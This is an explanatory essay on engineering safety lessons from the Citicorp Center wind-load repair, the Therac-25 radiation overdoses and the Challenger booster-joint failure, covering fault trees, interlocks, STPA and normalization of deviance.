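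Duthinh (2020), in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp Building design wind loads*, then examined results from the original Ontario tests and LeMessurier's 1995 lecture at MIT. LeMessurier said in the lecture that the tests had included the surrounding buildings and had shown higher overturning moments for face winds than for corner winds. He also showed a sketch in which a corner wind doubled the force in some braces. According to Duthinh, LeMessurier added the effects of two face winds as if both loads were static and perfectly correlated, meaning that they never fluctuated out of step. A brace that carries 100 from each face would then carry 200. Computers in 1978 could not track the load on every brace from moment to moment, so engineers had to combine averages and typical fluctuations by some rule, and the rule LeMessurier used was too severe. Duthinh calls the doubling the major reason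 for the repair, though not the only one.

The doubling differs from the 40% increase in the other accounts because it adds two loads of 100 instead of two loads of 71. Duthinh notes that the current American standard requires engineers to apply simultaneous wind loads at 75% of their separate values. For the same brace, that gives 75 + 75 = 150, which is more than LeMessurier's 140. An engineer who applied this rule to the braces today would therefore also look beyond face winds, as LeMessurier did. The rule is a rough one for buildings in general, though, and the NIST calculation is better evidence of what wind does to a tower of this shape.

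### Were four bolts enough?

Park and colleagues had no complete set of blueprints for Citicorp Center, so they analysed their own version of the tower, with steel sized to meet a modern standard. Their tower had no sloping crown and stood in open terrain, not among the skyscrapers of Midtown. The Ontario tests partly address the difference in terrain, since they included the neighbouring buildings and also found face winds worse. But the Ontario results that Duthinh examined were moments on the whole building, while LeMessurier was concerned about the forces in individual braces. Davenport's team had calculated those forces in 1978 from the original recordings, and LeMessurier based his sixteen-year estimate on them. Duthinh finds it surprising that LeMessurier went ahead with the repair based on such a simplified calculation, because he had first consulted Davenport, who had developed methods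 for dealing with randomly fluctuating wind.

In NIST's *Blown Away*, Duthinh writes that if the tower had been safely designed for face winds, it would also have been safe for quartering winds, bolted or welded, and the strengthening would have been unnecessary. The larger gap is that the NIST team did not test whether the bolts as installed were adequate for face winds. Their analysis modelled whole braces, not splices, and combined the wind with a generous allowance for weight. Added weight makes the test harsher for a brace in compression, but it counteracts the wind's pull on a splice.

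With four bolts, the tower may have been too weak even if LeMessurier was wrong about corner winds. The missing safety margin and the miscalculated weight would have weakened the joints whichever way the wind blew. If LeMessurier's figure of 14 bolts included the full 160% increase, removing it leaves 14 ÷ 2.6, or about 5.4 bolts, which is still more than four. This is a rough calculation, and Davenport's higher forces may account for some of the 14. Leslie Robertson, the engineer whom the insurers' lawyers brought in, insisted on re-evaluating the whole structure during the repair, including its sensitivity to quartering winds. Kremer reports that Robertson's office later wrote a letter implying that the problems were worse than LeMessurier had acknowledged.

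Greenburg's book might have settled some of this. He found LeMessurier's main record of the crisis, known as Project SERENE, in an archive at Harvard, and he had Morgenstern's interview notes. But he told ENR that he had concentrated more on the human story than the engineering, and Marani (2025), in *‘The Great Miscalculation’ Offers a Riveting Account of a Would-Be Crisis*, regrets that the book has no technical drawings. The reviews by ENR, Marani, ASCE and Holland do not mention the NIST results, and no engineer seems to have published a detailed reply to them. A storm can no longer test the four-bolt splices as Bethlehem built them, because the plates are in place. An answer would require someone to apply the original wind-tunnel recordings to the splices as they were before the repair.

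LeMessurier was right to act on the alarm, even if it was mistaken. If he had given his calculation only a one in ten chance of being correct, his estimate of the yearly risk of collapse with the damper out of action would still have been 1 in 160. A collapse could have killed thousands, and the repair cost between $4 million and $8 million. By the *Fault Tree Handbook*'s definition, he made a correct decision on the information available.

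A flaw found on paper can itself be an error, so it needs the same scrutiny as the design. When LeMessurier presented his findings to the lawyers, Robertson's first response was that "if this is in fact the case", the problem was very serious. Hurricane season was under way, so there was good reason to start welding before anyone had settled whether the findings were correct, but less reason to leave that question open afterwards. LeMessurier did not publish his calculations, and other engineers did not learn why the tower had needed the repair until 1995.

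## Therac-25: software faults that depended on the operator's timing

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. The previous model had interlocks, devices that physically prevent a dangerous action even if the software commands it. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied largely on software instead. The purpose of the interlocks was well known, whereas nobody had written down the protection that Citicorp Center lost in the switch from welds to bolts. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25s in the United States and Canada gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. Three of them died of the effects, including a man who already had terminal cancer.

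The main account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits and regulators' files. Nancy Leveson later developed STPA.

### Two beams from one machine

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons to as much as 25 million electron volts. Electrons can treat tumours near the surface of the body. To reach deeper tumours, the machine fired the electrons at a target, which gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current that electron treatment did.

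A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. The electron position had magnets that spread the beam over a safe area, and the X-ray position had the target and the filter. A third position had a mirror and a lamp that showed the operator where the beam would land, and the beam was supposed to stay off while the turntable was there. The main danger was an X-ray-strength current with the turntable in the electron or mirror position.

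Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French partner built the earlier Therac-20 by adding a computer to a design that hospitals had already used without one. They kept the design's mechanical interlocks and its independent circuits for monitoring the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and chose to leave out some of this hardware. One programmer wrote the software over several years, adapting parts of the programs from two earlier machines. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

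### The fault tree of 1983

AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It also noted that software does not wear out, and attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and to random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

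A programming error is present in every copy of the software from the first day and produces the same result whenever the same circumstances recur, even though software doesn't wear out. AECL's analysts left such errors out, so they estimated only how often the computer would break and omitted the greater danger of a working computer running a faulty program.

The tree did include the right events. It gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 250 million. The report justified neither number. The cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had two wrong-mode errors within three weeks in the spring of 1986. It treated more than 500 patients in its first two years with the machine. If each had 20 treatments, and the wrong-mode figure was the chance per treatment, the chance of even one such error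 in those two years would have been about 1 in 25,000.

### Eight seconds in Tyler

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler was preparing a man for electron treatment of his upper back. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, since most treatments used X-rays, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". The other entries were correct, so she pressed the return key until she reached the bottom of the screen, where the message "beam ready" appeared. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54".

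The screen showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt the first burst as something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second hit his arm. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so the operator didn't know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door. He had been prescribed 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations estimated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later.

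The cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes reaches shared data first. The Therac-25 ran several routines at once, and they communicated through shared variables. The keyboard routine stored the treatment mode in one of these variables. The data-entry routine read it to choose the beam settings, while a separate routine read it to position the turntable. After choosing the beam settings, the data-entry routine spent about eight seconds setting the magnets that bend the beam.

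The program did check for edits during those eight seconds, but only while a certain flag was on, and it switched the flag off after the first of several delays, so it missed any later edit. A second variable marked data entry as complete once the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen, even if the cursor had since moved away. In the possible sequence below, the eight seconds come from Leveson and Turner, and the other times are illustrative.

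| Seconds | Operator | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Types "x" | Stores "X-ray"; data-entry routine loads the X-ray beam settings and starts on the magnets |
| 2 | Reaches the bottom of the screen | Keyboard routine marks data entry as complete |
| 4 | Moves up and changes "x" to "e" | Stores "electron"; another routine moves the turntable to the electron position |
| 6 | Returns to the bottom | Data entry is still marked as complete |
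| 8 | Is ready to turn on the beam | Magnets are set; data-entry routine finishes with the X-ray settings still loaded |

The screen and the turntable now matched the operator's correction, but the beam settings did not, and no part of the program checked for the mismatch. The machine delivered a concentrated beam at X-ray strength, which overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose and caused their low reading.

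If the operator had still been filling in the form when the magnets were ready, the data-entry routine would have run again and reread the mode, so a slow typist was less likely to trigger the fault. Before AECL installed the first machine, operators complained that typing in each treatment took too long, so the company let them copy existing values by pressing return. This let operators get through the whole screen, go back for a correction and return to the bottom within eight seconds.

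Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine after the accident and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and they suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found none, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction while treating another patient for skin cancer on his face, and the patient died within three weeks.

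This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and worked through the steps with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They found that the fault depended on typing speed, and Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it reliably. The next day an AECL engineer phoned to say he could not reproduce the error. After Hager told him to work quickly, AECL produced it on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam.

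AECL's engineers had not typed as fast as the operator, so their failure to find the fault was weak evidence that none existed. A tester who knew how hospital staff worked could have replayed the same corrections at different speeds. A reviewer could also have found the fault in the code by asking, for each shared variable, what would happen if its value changed just after a routine had read it. That kind of review takes a lot of work, but it can be done without running the machine.

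### The 256th pass

AECL was still negotiating its corrections with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a different fault injured a patient in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the treatment position, and turned on the beam. The beam struck the mirror at full energy. When the machine paused, he pressed "P", and the patient probably received a total of 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

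The software had a check to prevent this. While the machine was getting ready, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable's position before the beam could come on, but only if the variable was not zero. The variable occupied a single byte, which can hold nothing higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator had pressed "set" just as this happened, and the program skipped the check.

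If the command was equally likely to fall on any pass, the chance of hitting the gap was 1 in 256. A tester would have needed 177 attempts for an even chance of seeing the fault once, and 100 attempts would have missed it about two times in three. Reading the code is a much better check here, since a programmer who asked what happens when the byte is full would find the answer in seconds. AECL repaired the fault by setting the variable to a fixed number instead of adding to it.

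AECL looked for hardware faults for a week before it examined the software. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it had also suspected hardware, in that case a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the problem. It redesigned the switches and announced that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". In December 1985, a woman treated at Yakima developed a striped burn on her hip. Staff there later wrote that they had not believed it was an overdose, partly because of AECL's figure. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Ed Miller of the FDA later thought the counter fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident too.

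### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the older Therac-20 had the same fault. His centre used one to teach students. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem stopped for months. Borger found that new students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Certain sequences of edits triggered the fault that had killed the patients in Tyler, and this blew the Therac-20's fuses.

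The Therac-20 and the Therac-25 shared the faulty code, but the Therac-20 also had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and kept it from turning on when the error occurred. The two machines differed in other ways, but those circuits are enough to explain why the same error only blew fuses on the Therac-20 in Chicago but killed two patients treated with the Therac-25 in Tyler.

The designers of those circuits only had to know that an unspread beam is dangerous and stop it, without knowing about the data-entry routine. A program may reach a dangerous state in many ways, including some that no reviewer has thought of, but the state itself can be simple to describe and detect. If designers know which state is harmful, an interlock protects against it even when nobody foresaw the cause.

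The Hamilton accident shows how this could also have helped with the counter fault. In September 1985, a consultant hired by the clinic recommended that a system separate from the computer verify the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for such an interlock that November. Neither knew about the counter. AECL did not fit the interlock until after the second Yakima accident, which happened 14 months after the regulator's letter and which it would probably have prevented. When the Vancouver clinic added its own interlock to check the beam current, AECL called it redundant.

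Interlocks can also conceal the faults they protect against. The students in Chicago had been blowing fuses on the Therac-20 ever since it arrived, and nobody had traced the cause, so the machine's record was not good evidence that its software was safe to reuse. An interlock can also fail if its sensor is wrong. The Therac-25's dose monitor gave a low reading during the worst overdoses, so a shutdown circuit relying on that reading would have left the beam on.

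### What the code inspection could not rule out

The FDA required a new safety analysis, which AECL completed in 1988. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, describes the three parts of the analysis: an FMEA, a set of fault trees and an inspection of the code.

The new analysis included software. The FMEA treated any combination of software faults as a single event, so it did not rely on one part of the program to correct another. In the fault trees, AECL gave software events a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the machine's history. At that rate, the 11 installed machines, each running 40 hours a week, would together have any one type of software failure about every five months. This rate was far more cautious than the 1983 figures, but Leveson and Turner object to using the same rate for every type of software error, which they compare to using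 one rate for every way a car can fail.

Because software is hard to quantify, AECL also hired an outside consultant to inspect the most dangerous functions. The consultant judged the code for shutting off the beam and calibrating the dose to be straightforward, and found no path through it that would cause an error. The consultant also found no improper paths in the code for spreading the beam and selecting its energy. But that code was complex and used many variables, and the consultant had limited time, so the inspection could not provide "a high level of confidence" in its reliability. AECL therefore fitted interlocks for beam spreading and energy selection that worked independently of the computer.

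The review found nothing wrong, but it still led to a physical safeguard because the people responsible asked how likely it was to have found a fault. They could have applied the same reasoning in 1983. Leveson and Turner are sceptical of even the more confident finding, because it is hard to see how anyone could rule out every faulty path in a program whose routines ran at the same time and shared data.

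The corrected machine also had a circuit that cut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, and a sensor that showed the turntable's exact position. Miller wrote that the FDA could not be certain it had found every software error that might cause a wrong dose. But the agency was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

### STPA, applied to one command

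Leveson developed STPA for systems like this one, which can do harm even when all their parts work. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) divides the method into four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls what and what information comes back. They then look for circumstances in which each control action would be unsafe, and finally work out how those circumstances could arise.

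For the third step, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) lists four ways a control action can be inadequate. Here they are for the Therac-25's command to turn on the beam.

| How the command can be inadequate | Example on the Therac-25 |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The patient misses a treatment |
| Given when it is unsafe | The beam comes on at X-ray strength without the target and filter in place |
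| Given too early or too late | The beam comes on before the machine has acted on the operator's last correction |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The beam stays on after the patient has received the full dose |

In the fourth step, an analyst takes the second row and asks how the software could give the command with the turntable in the wrong place. The software acts on stored values, which can differ from the machine's actual state. A switch might send the wrong signal, a routine might use a mode that the operator has since changed, or the program might skip the position check. Even without discovering the one-byte counter, the analyst can write a useful safety requirement that the beam must stay off unless an independent sensor confirms that the turntable matches the beam settings.

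This is easy to write after the accidents. AECL also may not have needed STPA to reach the same conclusion, since its 1983 fault tree already included "Computer selects wrong mode". If the analysts had admitted that they could not estimate the probability of that event, they could have asked for the same interlock. STPA's advantage in this case is that it does not assign probabilities, so an analyst cannot dismiss an unsafe command by giving it a tiny one. STPA also requires analysts to consider the timing of commands, which would have directed their attention to what happens when an operator makes a late correction.

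### STPA compared with FMEA

Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with a standard aerospace procedure that includes FMEA and fault trees, using the standard's own example, an aircraft wheel brake. They reported that STPA identified hazards that the standard's analysis had omitted, especially ones involving software, people and operations. But Leveson invented STPA, so she is not a neutral judge of it, and a published example may be less thorough than a real analysis. One engineer in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), a discussion on a system safety mailing list, called using such an example a standard way to compare methods but was wary of generalizing from it.

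*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports an independent test at the University of Stuttgart with 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each system. They had two hours per task to list safety requirements.

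| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of the different types of requirement | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Time taken (minutes) | 116 | 94 | 88 |

With STPA, the students listed about 36% more requirements than with FMEA but took 23% longer, so they listed only about 10% more per minute. They used nearly all of their two hours and might have listed more with extra time.

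Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which usually means the share of everything there was to find. Here the total was only what the groups listed using the three methods combined. The three shares add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that a requirement found with two methods counted twice. The figures therefore show which method produced longer lists, not how much each one missed. The sample was small, with three group reports per method, and most of the students had little experience of safety analysis.

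Sulaman and colleagues, however, concluded that FMEA and STPA gave similar results. They carried out an FMEA of a system that brakes a car automatically to avoid a collision and compared it with an earlier STPA of the same system. Their FMEA included software defects, faulty interfaces and timing problems as possible causes, whereas the US Department of Defense's classic version excludes software. A team that extends FMEA in this way may get much of the benefit of STPA.

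In a case study of an autonomous boat, *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis* (2018) found that STPA, combined with an extension for security, could take longer than a variant of FMEA but also help analysts identify more hazards. This fits the Stuttgart result. STPA seems worth the extra time for systems that depend on software, but a longer list of hazards is weak evidence that a method prevents accidents. The Stuttgart and car-braking studies compared lists with each other, not with failures the systems later had.

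### Thirty years later

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that engineers have still not learned the main lessons. They continue to replace hardware interlocks with software, and where they keep the interlocks, software often controls them. Leveson also points out that the Therac-25 was unusual because coding errors caused the accidents at Tyler and Yakima. Nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, as with the anti-theft device that stranded cars on ferries, and a reviewer who only checks that a program meets its requirements will miss those flaws.

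Leveson is especially critical of numerical risk assessments. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, somebody had used such an assessment to convince decision-makers that the accident could not happen. These accidents alone cannot show how often risk assessments mislead people, because they leave out the systems that ran safely. Leveson recommends the US Navy's submarine safety programme as a better model. It accepts only evidence that people can verify and does not allow predicted probabilities. The Navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963. In the next 54 years it lost none that the programme covered, though submarines and their crews' training must have changed in other ways too.

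Leveson also thinks that standards should not prescribe particular techniques such as FMEA, because these can go out of date long before anyone revises the standard. The studies comparing FMEA with STPA are too small to show whether FMEA is already out of date for software.

*Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account, gives more weight to what the operator saw. It attributes two deaths to software bugs, a badly designed interface, an obscure error message, and the machine's failure to shut down permanently after detecting a serious problem. Leveson and Turner had called the interface "really a side issue". The physicist has a strong case, at least on the shutdown. In November 1985, Canada's regulator had asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment, so that an operator could not resume it by pressing one key. AECL instead reduced the number of times the operator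 could resume by pressing "P" from five to three. In Tyler, the operator pressed it once, and the first patient received a second burst. A full stop would have prevented that burst, and if the machine had stayed off until somebody could explain Malfunction 54, it would not have injured the second patient.

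## Challenger: anomalies accepted at successive reviews

Like the hospital in Tyler, NASA kept using a machine after a clear warning. It flew the space shuttle for more than four years with a fault in its booster rockets that engineers had found, measured and discussed. On 28 January 1986 hot gas burned through a joint in one of the boosters, and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. NASA's list of critical items already gave the effect of a leak in that joint as "loss of mission, vehicle and crew".

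### A joint that opened instead of closing

Each booster was a stack of four steel segments filled with solid fuel. Workers connected the segments at the launch site through three field joints, where the rim of one segment slotted into a U-shaped groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap, and putty kept the burning gas away from them. At ignition, the rising pressure would push the primary ring tightly into the gap. If that ring leaked, the secondary ring would seal the joint in the same way. A similar pair of rings sealed the joint between each booster and its nozzle.

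Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, calculated that pressure would close the joint more tightly. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the joint's O-rings.

In 1977 Thiokol tested a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor, and the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause significant problems. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, were much more worried. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and drafted a memo in January 1978 warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". He drafted another a year later, and the Commission found no reply to either.

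The joint's opening was especially bad for the secondary ring, which was the backup seal. In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having two independent seals, although it noted in the same entry that nobody could verify that the secondary ring would work once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work and reclassified the joint as a single point failure. The joint no longer met NASA's requirement that such systems survive one failure, so NASA waived the requirement in March 1983. Glynn Lunney, a manager who handled the waiver, told the Commission that he had still expected two working seals most of the time.

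### From no erosion to "within experience base"

After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. They found no deeper erosion in a field joint on any later flight before Challenger's last. Before each launch, NASA held a series of flight readiness reviews, starting with the contractors and ending with senior officials at headquarters. Nobody mentioned the erosion at any of the reviews for the third flight. The Rogers Commission traced how the reviews treated later damage.

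| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Treatment at the next headquarters review to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of about 0.04 inches in a field joint and a nozzle joint | "Acceptable" |
| 41-D, August 1984 | Erosion in two joints; first soot behind a primary ring | "Allowable" |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot past primary rings in four joints; heat damage to a secondary ring | "Acceptable risk", because of "limited exposure and redundancy" |
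| 51-B, April 1985 | A nozzle's primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; its secondary ring lost 0.032 | "Closed" |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Nozzle erosion of 0.075 inches; soot past primary rings in two field joints | Nozzle erosion "within previously accepted experience" |

The reviewers had an argument for accepting the damage. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held three times the motor's pressure. That left a margin of about 5%. In a later test, a ring sealed with 0.125 inches missing. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, told the Commission that this gave a margin of two and a half, because the worst erosion in a field joint had been 0.053 inches. But 0.125 inches was only 1.4 times the calculated maximum of 0.090.

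The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, rejected this use of a safety factor in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He compared the rings to a new bridge. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, because the beam was not supposed to crack, and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. Feynman also pointed out that the erosion formula came from fitting a curve to data, some of which lay at twice the fitted value, so erosion of twice the prediction was quite possible.

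The nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the predicted limit of 0.090. Mulloy said the limit applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this one never had. Technicians checked the rings by pumping air between them, but at 100 pounds per square inch the putty could hide a leak, so they raised the pressure for nozzle joints to 200, as they already had for field joints.

The higher test pressure also blew holes in the putty, and these holes focused the hot gas into jets. As the nozzle test pressure rose from 50 to 100 and then 200, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect but accepted it in order to find rings that could not seal.

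Mulloy also imposed a launch constraint, which barred further flights until somebody resolved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved those flights did not know about the constraint. In December 1985 Brian Russell of Thiokol asked for the O-ring problem to be closed in the tracking system, although his team was still looking for a solution. He told the Commission that he did so because he had been asked to.

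### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch pad would fall to around 20°F overnight. That evening they held a teleconference with NASA managers at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, had warned his company in July 1985 that a failure in a field joint could cause "loss of human life". He now argued that cold would harden the rubber seals and slow their movement into the gap, and compared this to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack.

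In a bench test, Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates, then moved the plates apart to see whether the rubber stayed in contact with them. At 100°F it did. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. The secondary O-ring, which served as the backup, had only a fraction of a second to seal at ignition, so the 75°F result cast doubt on it even in warm weather. Boisjoly had been relying on the primary O-ring to seal in the first 0.17 seconds, before the joint opened much, and he feared that cold would delay that seal.

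Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. According to the Rogers Commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected to creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and said the rule might mean waiting until April.

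Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their objections. The most senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended the launch. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference.

Lund later explained that he was used to proving to Marshall that a booster was ready, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which he could not do.

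### The flights missing from the comparison

Boisjoly pointed to flight 51-C, which had launched at 53°F and had the blackest soot anyone had seen behind a ring. Somebody replied that flight 61-A had launched at 75°F and had soot too. The seven flights with field-joint damage had joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which shows no obvious pattern. The comparison left out the undamaged flights, which could have settled the argument. According to the Commission, the managers considered only the damaged flights, while *Case study*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, blames the engineers for the omission.

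| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

These figures come from the Commission's list of flights, excluding the one whose boosters sank. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250. The higher leak-test pressure doesn't explain why damage was more common on cold flights. Among the 15 flights after the field-joint test pressure rose to 200 psi, all four cold flights had damage, compared with two of the eleven warmer flights.

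Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers. The engineers had more data than they used, but the pattern was harder to see than the table suggests. Counting nozzle joints as well as field joints, 10 of the 19 warm flights had damage. Three motors fired on the ground at 40 to 49°F had no field-joint damage, and Mulloy cited tests at 40°F in support of the launch. But technicians had smoothed the putty in the test motors before firing them, which probably removed some of the holes that caused erosion in flight.

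In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published an analysis of the 23 flights, which the University of Waterloo uses to teach the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. The curve they fitted gives the probability *p* that any one of the six primary field-joint rings suffers damage at a temperature of *T* degrees Fahrenheit:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × *T*

At 60°F, each of the six O-rings has about a 14% chance of damage, so on average fewer than one would be damaged. The joint temperature at Challenger's launch was 31°F. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* calculates the chance at that temperature as 82%, or an average of about five damaged rings out of six.

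Most damaged rings still sealed, so the risk of disaster was lower than the risk of damage. Dalal and colleagues put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and 2% or more at 60°F. These estimates are very uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch. In a student reanalysis, Jackson found that the 95% confidence interval for the probability of damage to a single ring at 36°F ran from 12.6% to 97.4%. The flights gave good evidence that cold made damage more likely, but not of how much more likely it would be at freezing point, and that uncertainty was a reason to delay the launch.

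### Did the managers break the rules?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the launch expecting to find misconduct, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She worked through the Commission's evidence, including 160 interviews, and reached a different conclusion. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), Vaughan calls what she found the normalization of deviance.

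Vaughan describes a cycle. Engineers see a signal of potential danger, such as an eroded ring, and officially acknowledge it. They review the evidence, officially accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. The damage they accepted becomes the standard for judging the next damage. Nobody has to decide to lower the standard, because each group of reviewers compares the new finding with the last decision instead of the original design, in which gas never reached the rings. Psych Safety summarises the launch decision, on this view, as "conformity to norms rather than deviation from them". Vaughan adds that schedule pressure had become an ordinary part of the work, and that the layers of the organisation kept information from reaching the people at the top.

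The Commission called the decision to launch "flawed" and put more of the blame on managers. It found that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself, and that Thiokol had overruled its own engineers "to accommodate a major customer". The House Committee on Science and Technology also found that NASA's drive for 24 flights a year had created pressure. Boisjoly held that the managers had heard a clear warning of danger and overridden it, which is further than Vaughan would go.

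The documents from before 1986 mostly support Vaughan's account. In a February 1985 presentation, Thiokol described the damage as "not desirable" but "acceptable", and in August the company told headquarters that it was safe to keep flying. Even Boisjoly testified that the early sealing of the primary ring had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. On the night before the launch, he said he had no data to quantify his concern.

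Not everyone followed the rules, however. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and Marshall did not report this one. The teleconference also departed from normal practice, as both Boisjoly and Lund recognised, because the engineers had to prove that the booster would fail. Vaughan's mechanism better explains the four years of accepted erosion, but Boisjoly's account fits the final night better, because by then the engineers had noticed the danger and proposed a limit, and managers talked Thiokol out of it. Hindsight makes the engineers' warning look more decisive than it sounded at the time, but the recommendation not to launch was clear.

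### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Engineers at the main engines' manufacturer estimated the chance of failure for the engines alone at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at Marshall estimated it at 1 in 300 and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

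The 24 safe flights before the accident were weak evidence for the managers' view of the risk, because even if 1 flight in 100 fails, the chance of 24 successes in a row is 79%. The record of solid-fuel rockets in general was a better guide, with 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

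Feynman also found standards slipping in the main engines, which suggests the trouble went beyond the booster team. Engineers originally certified an engine for only half the running time that two test engines had survived. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, they set the limit at the running time of the earliest known crack, which removed the twofold safety margin. Some then argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke.

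### Columbia, and rules that hold

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint, set up a new safety office and changed how it ranked critical failure modes. A committee of the National Academies called the new ranking method "a significant step forward". In January 2003, during the launch of the shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and punched a hole in the shuttle's left wing. Hot gas got in through the hole when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

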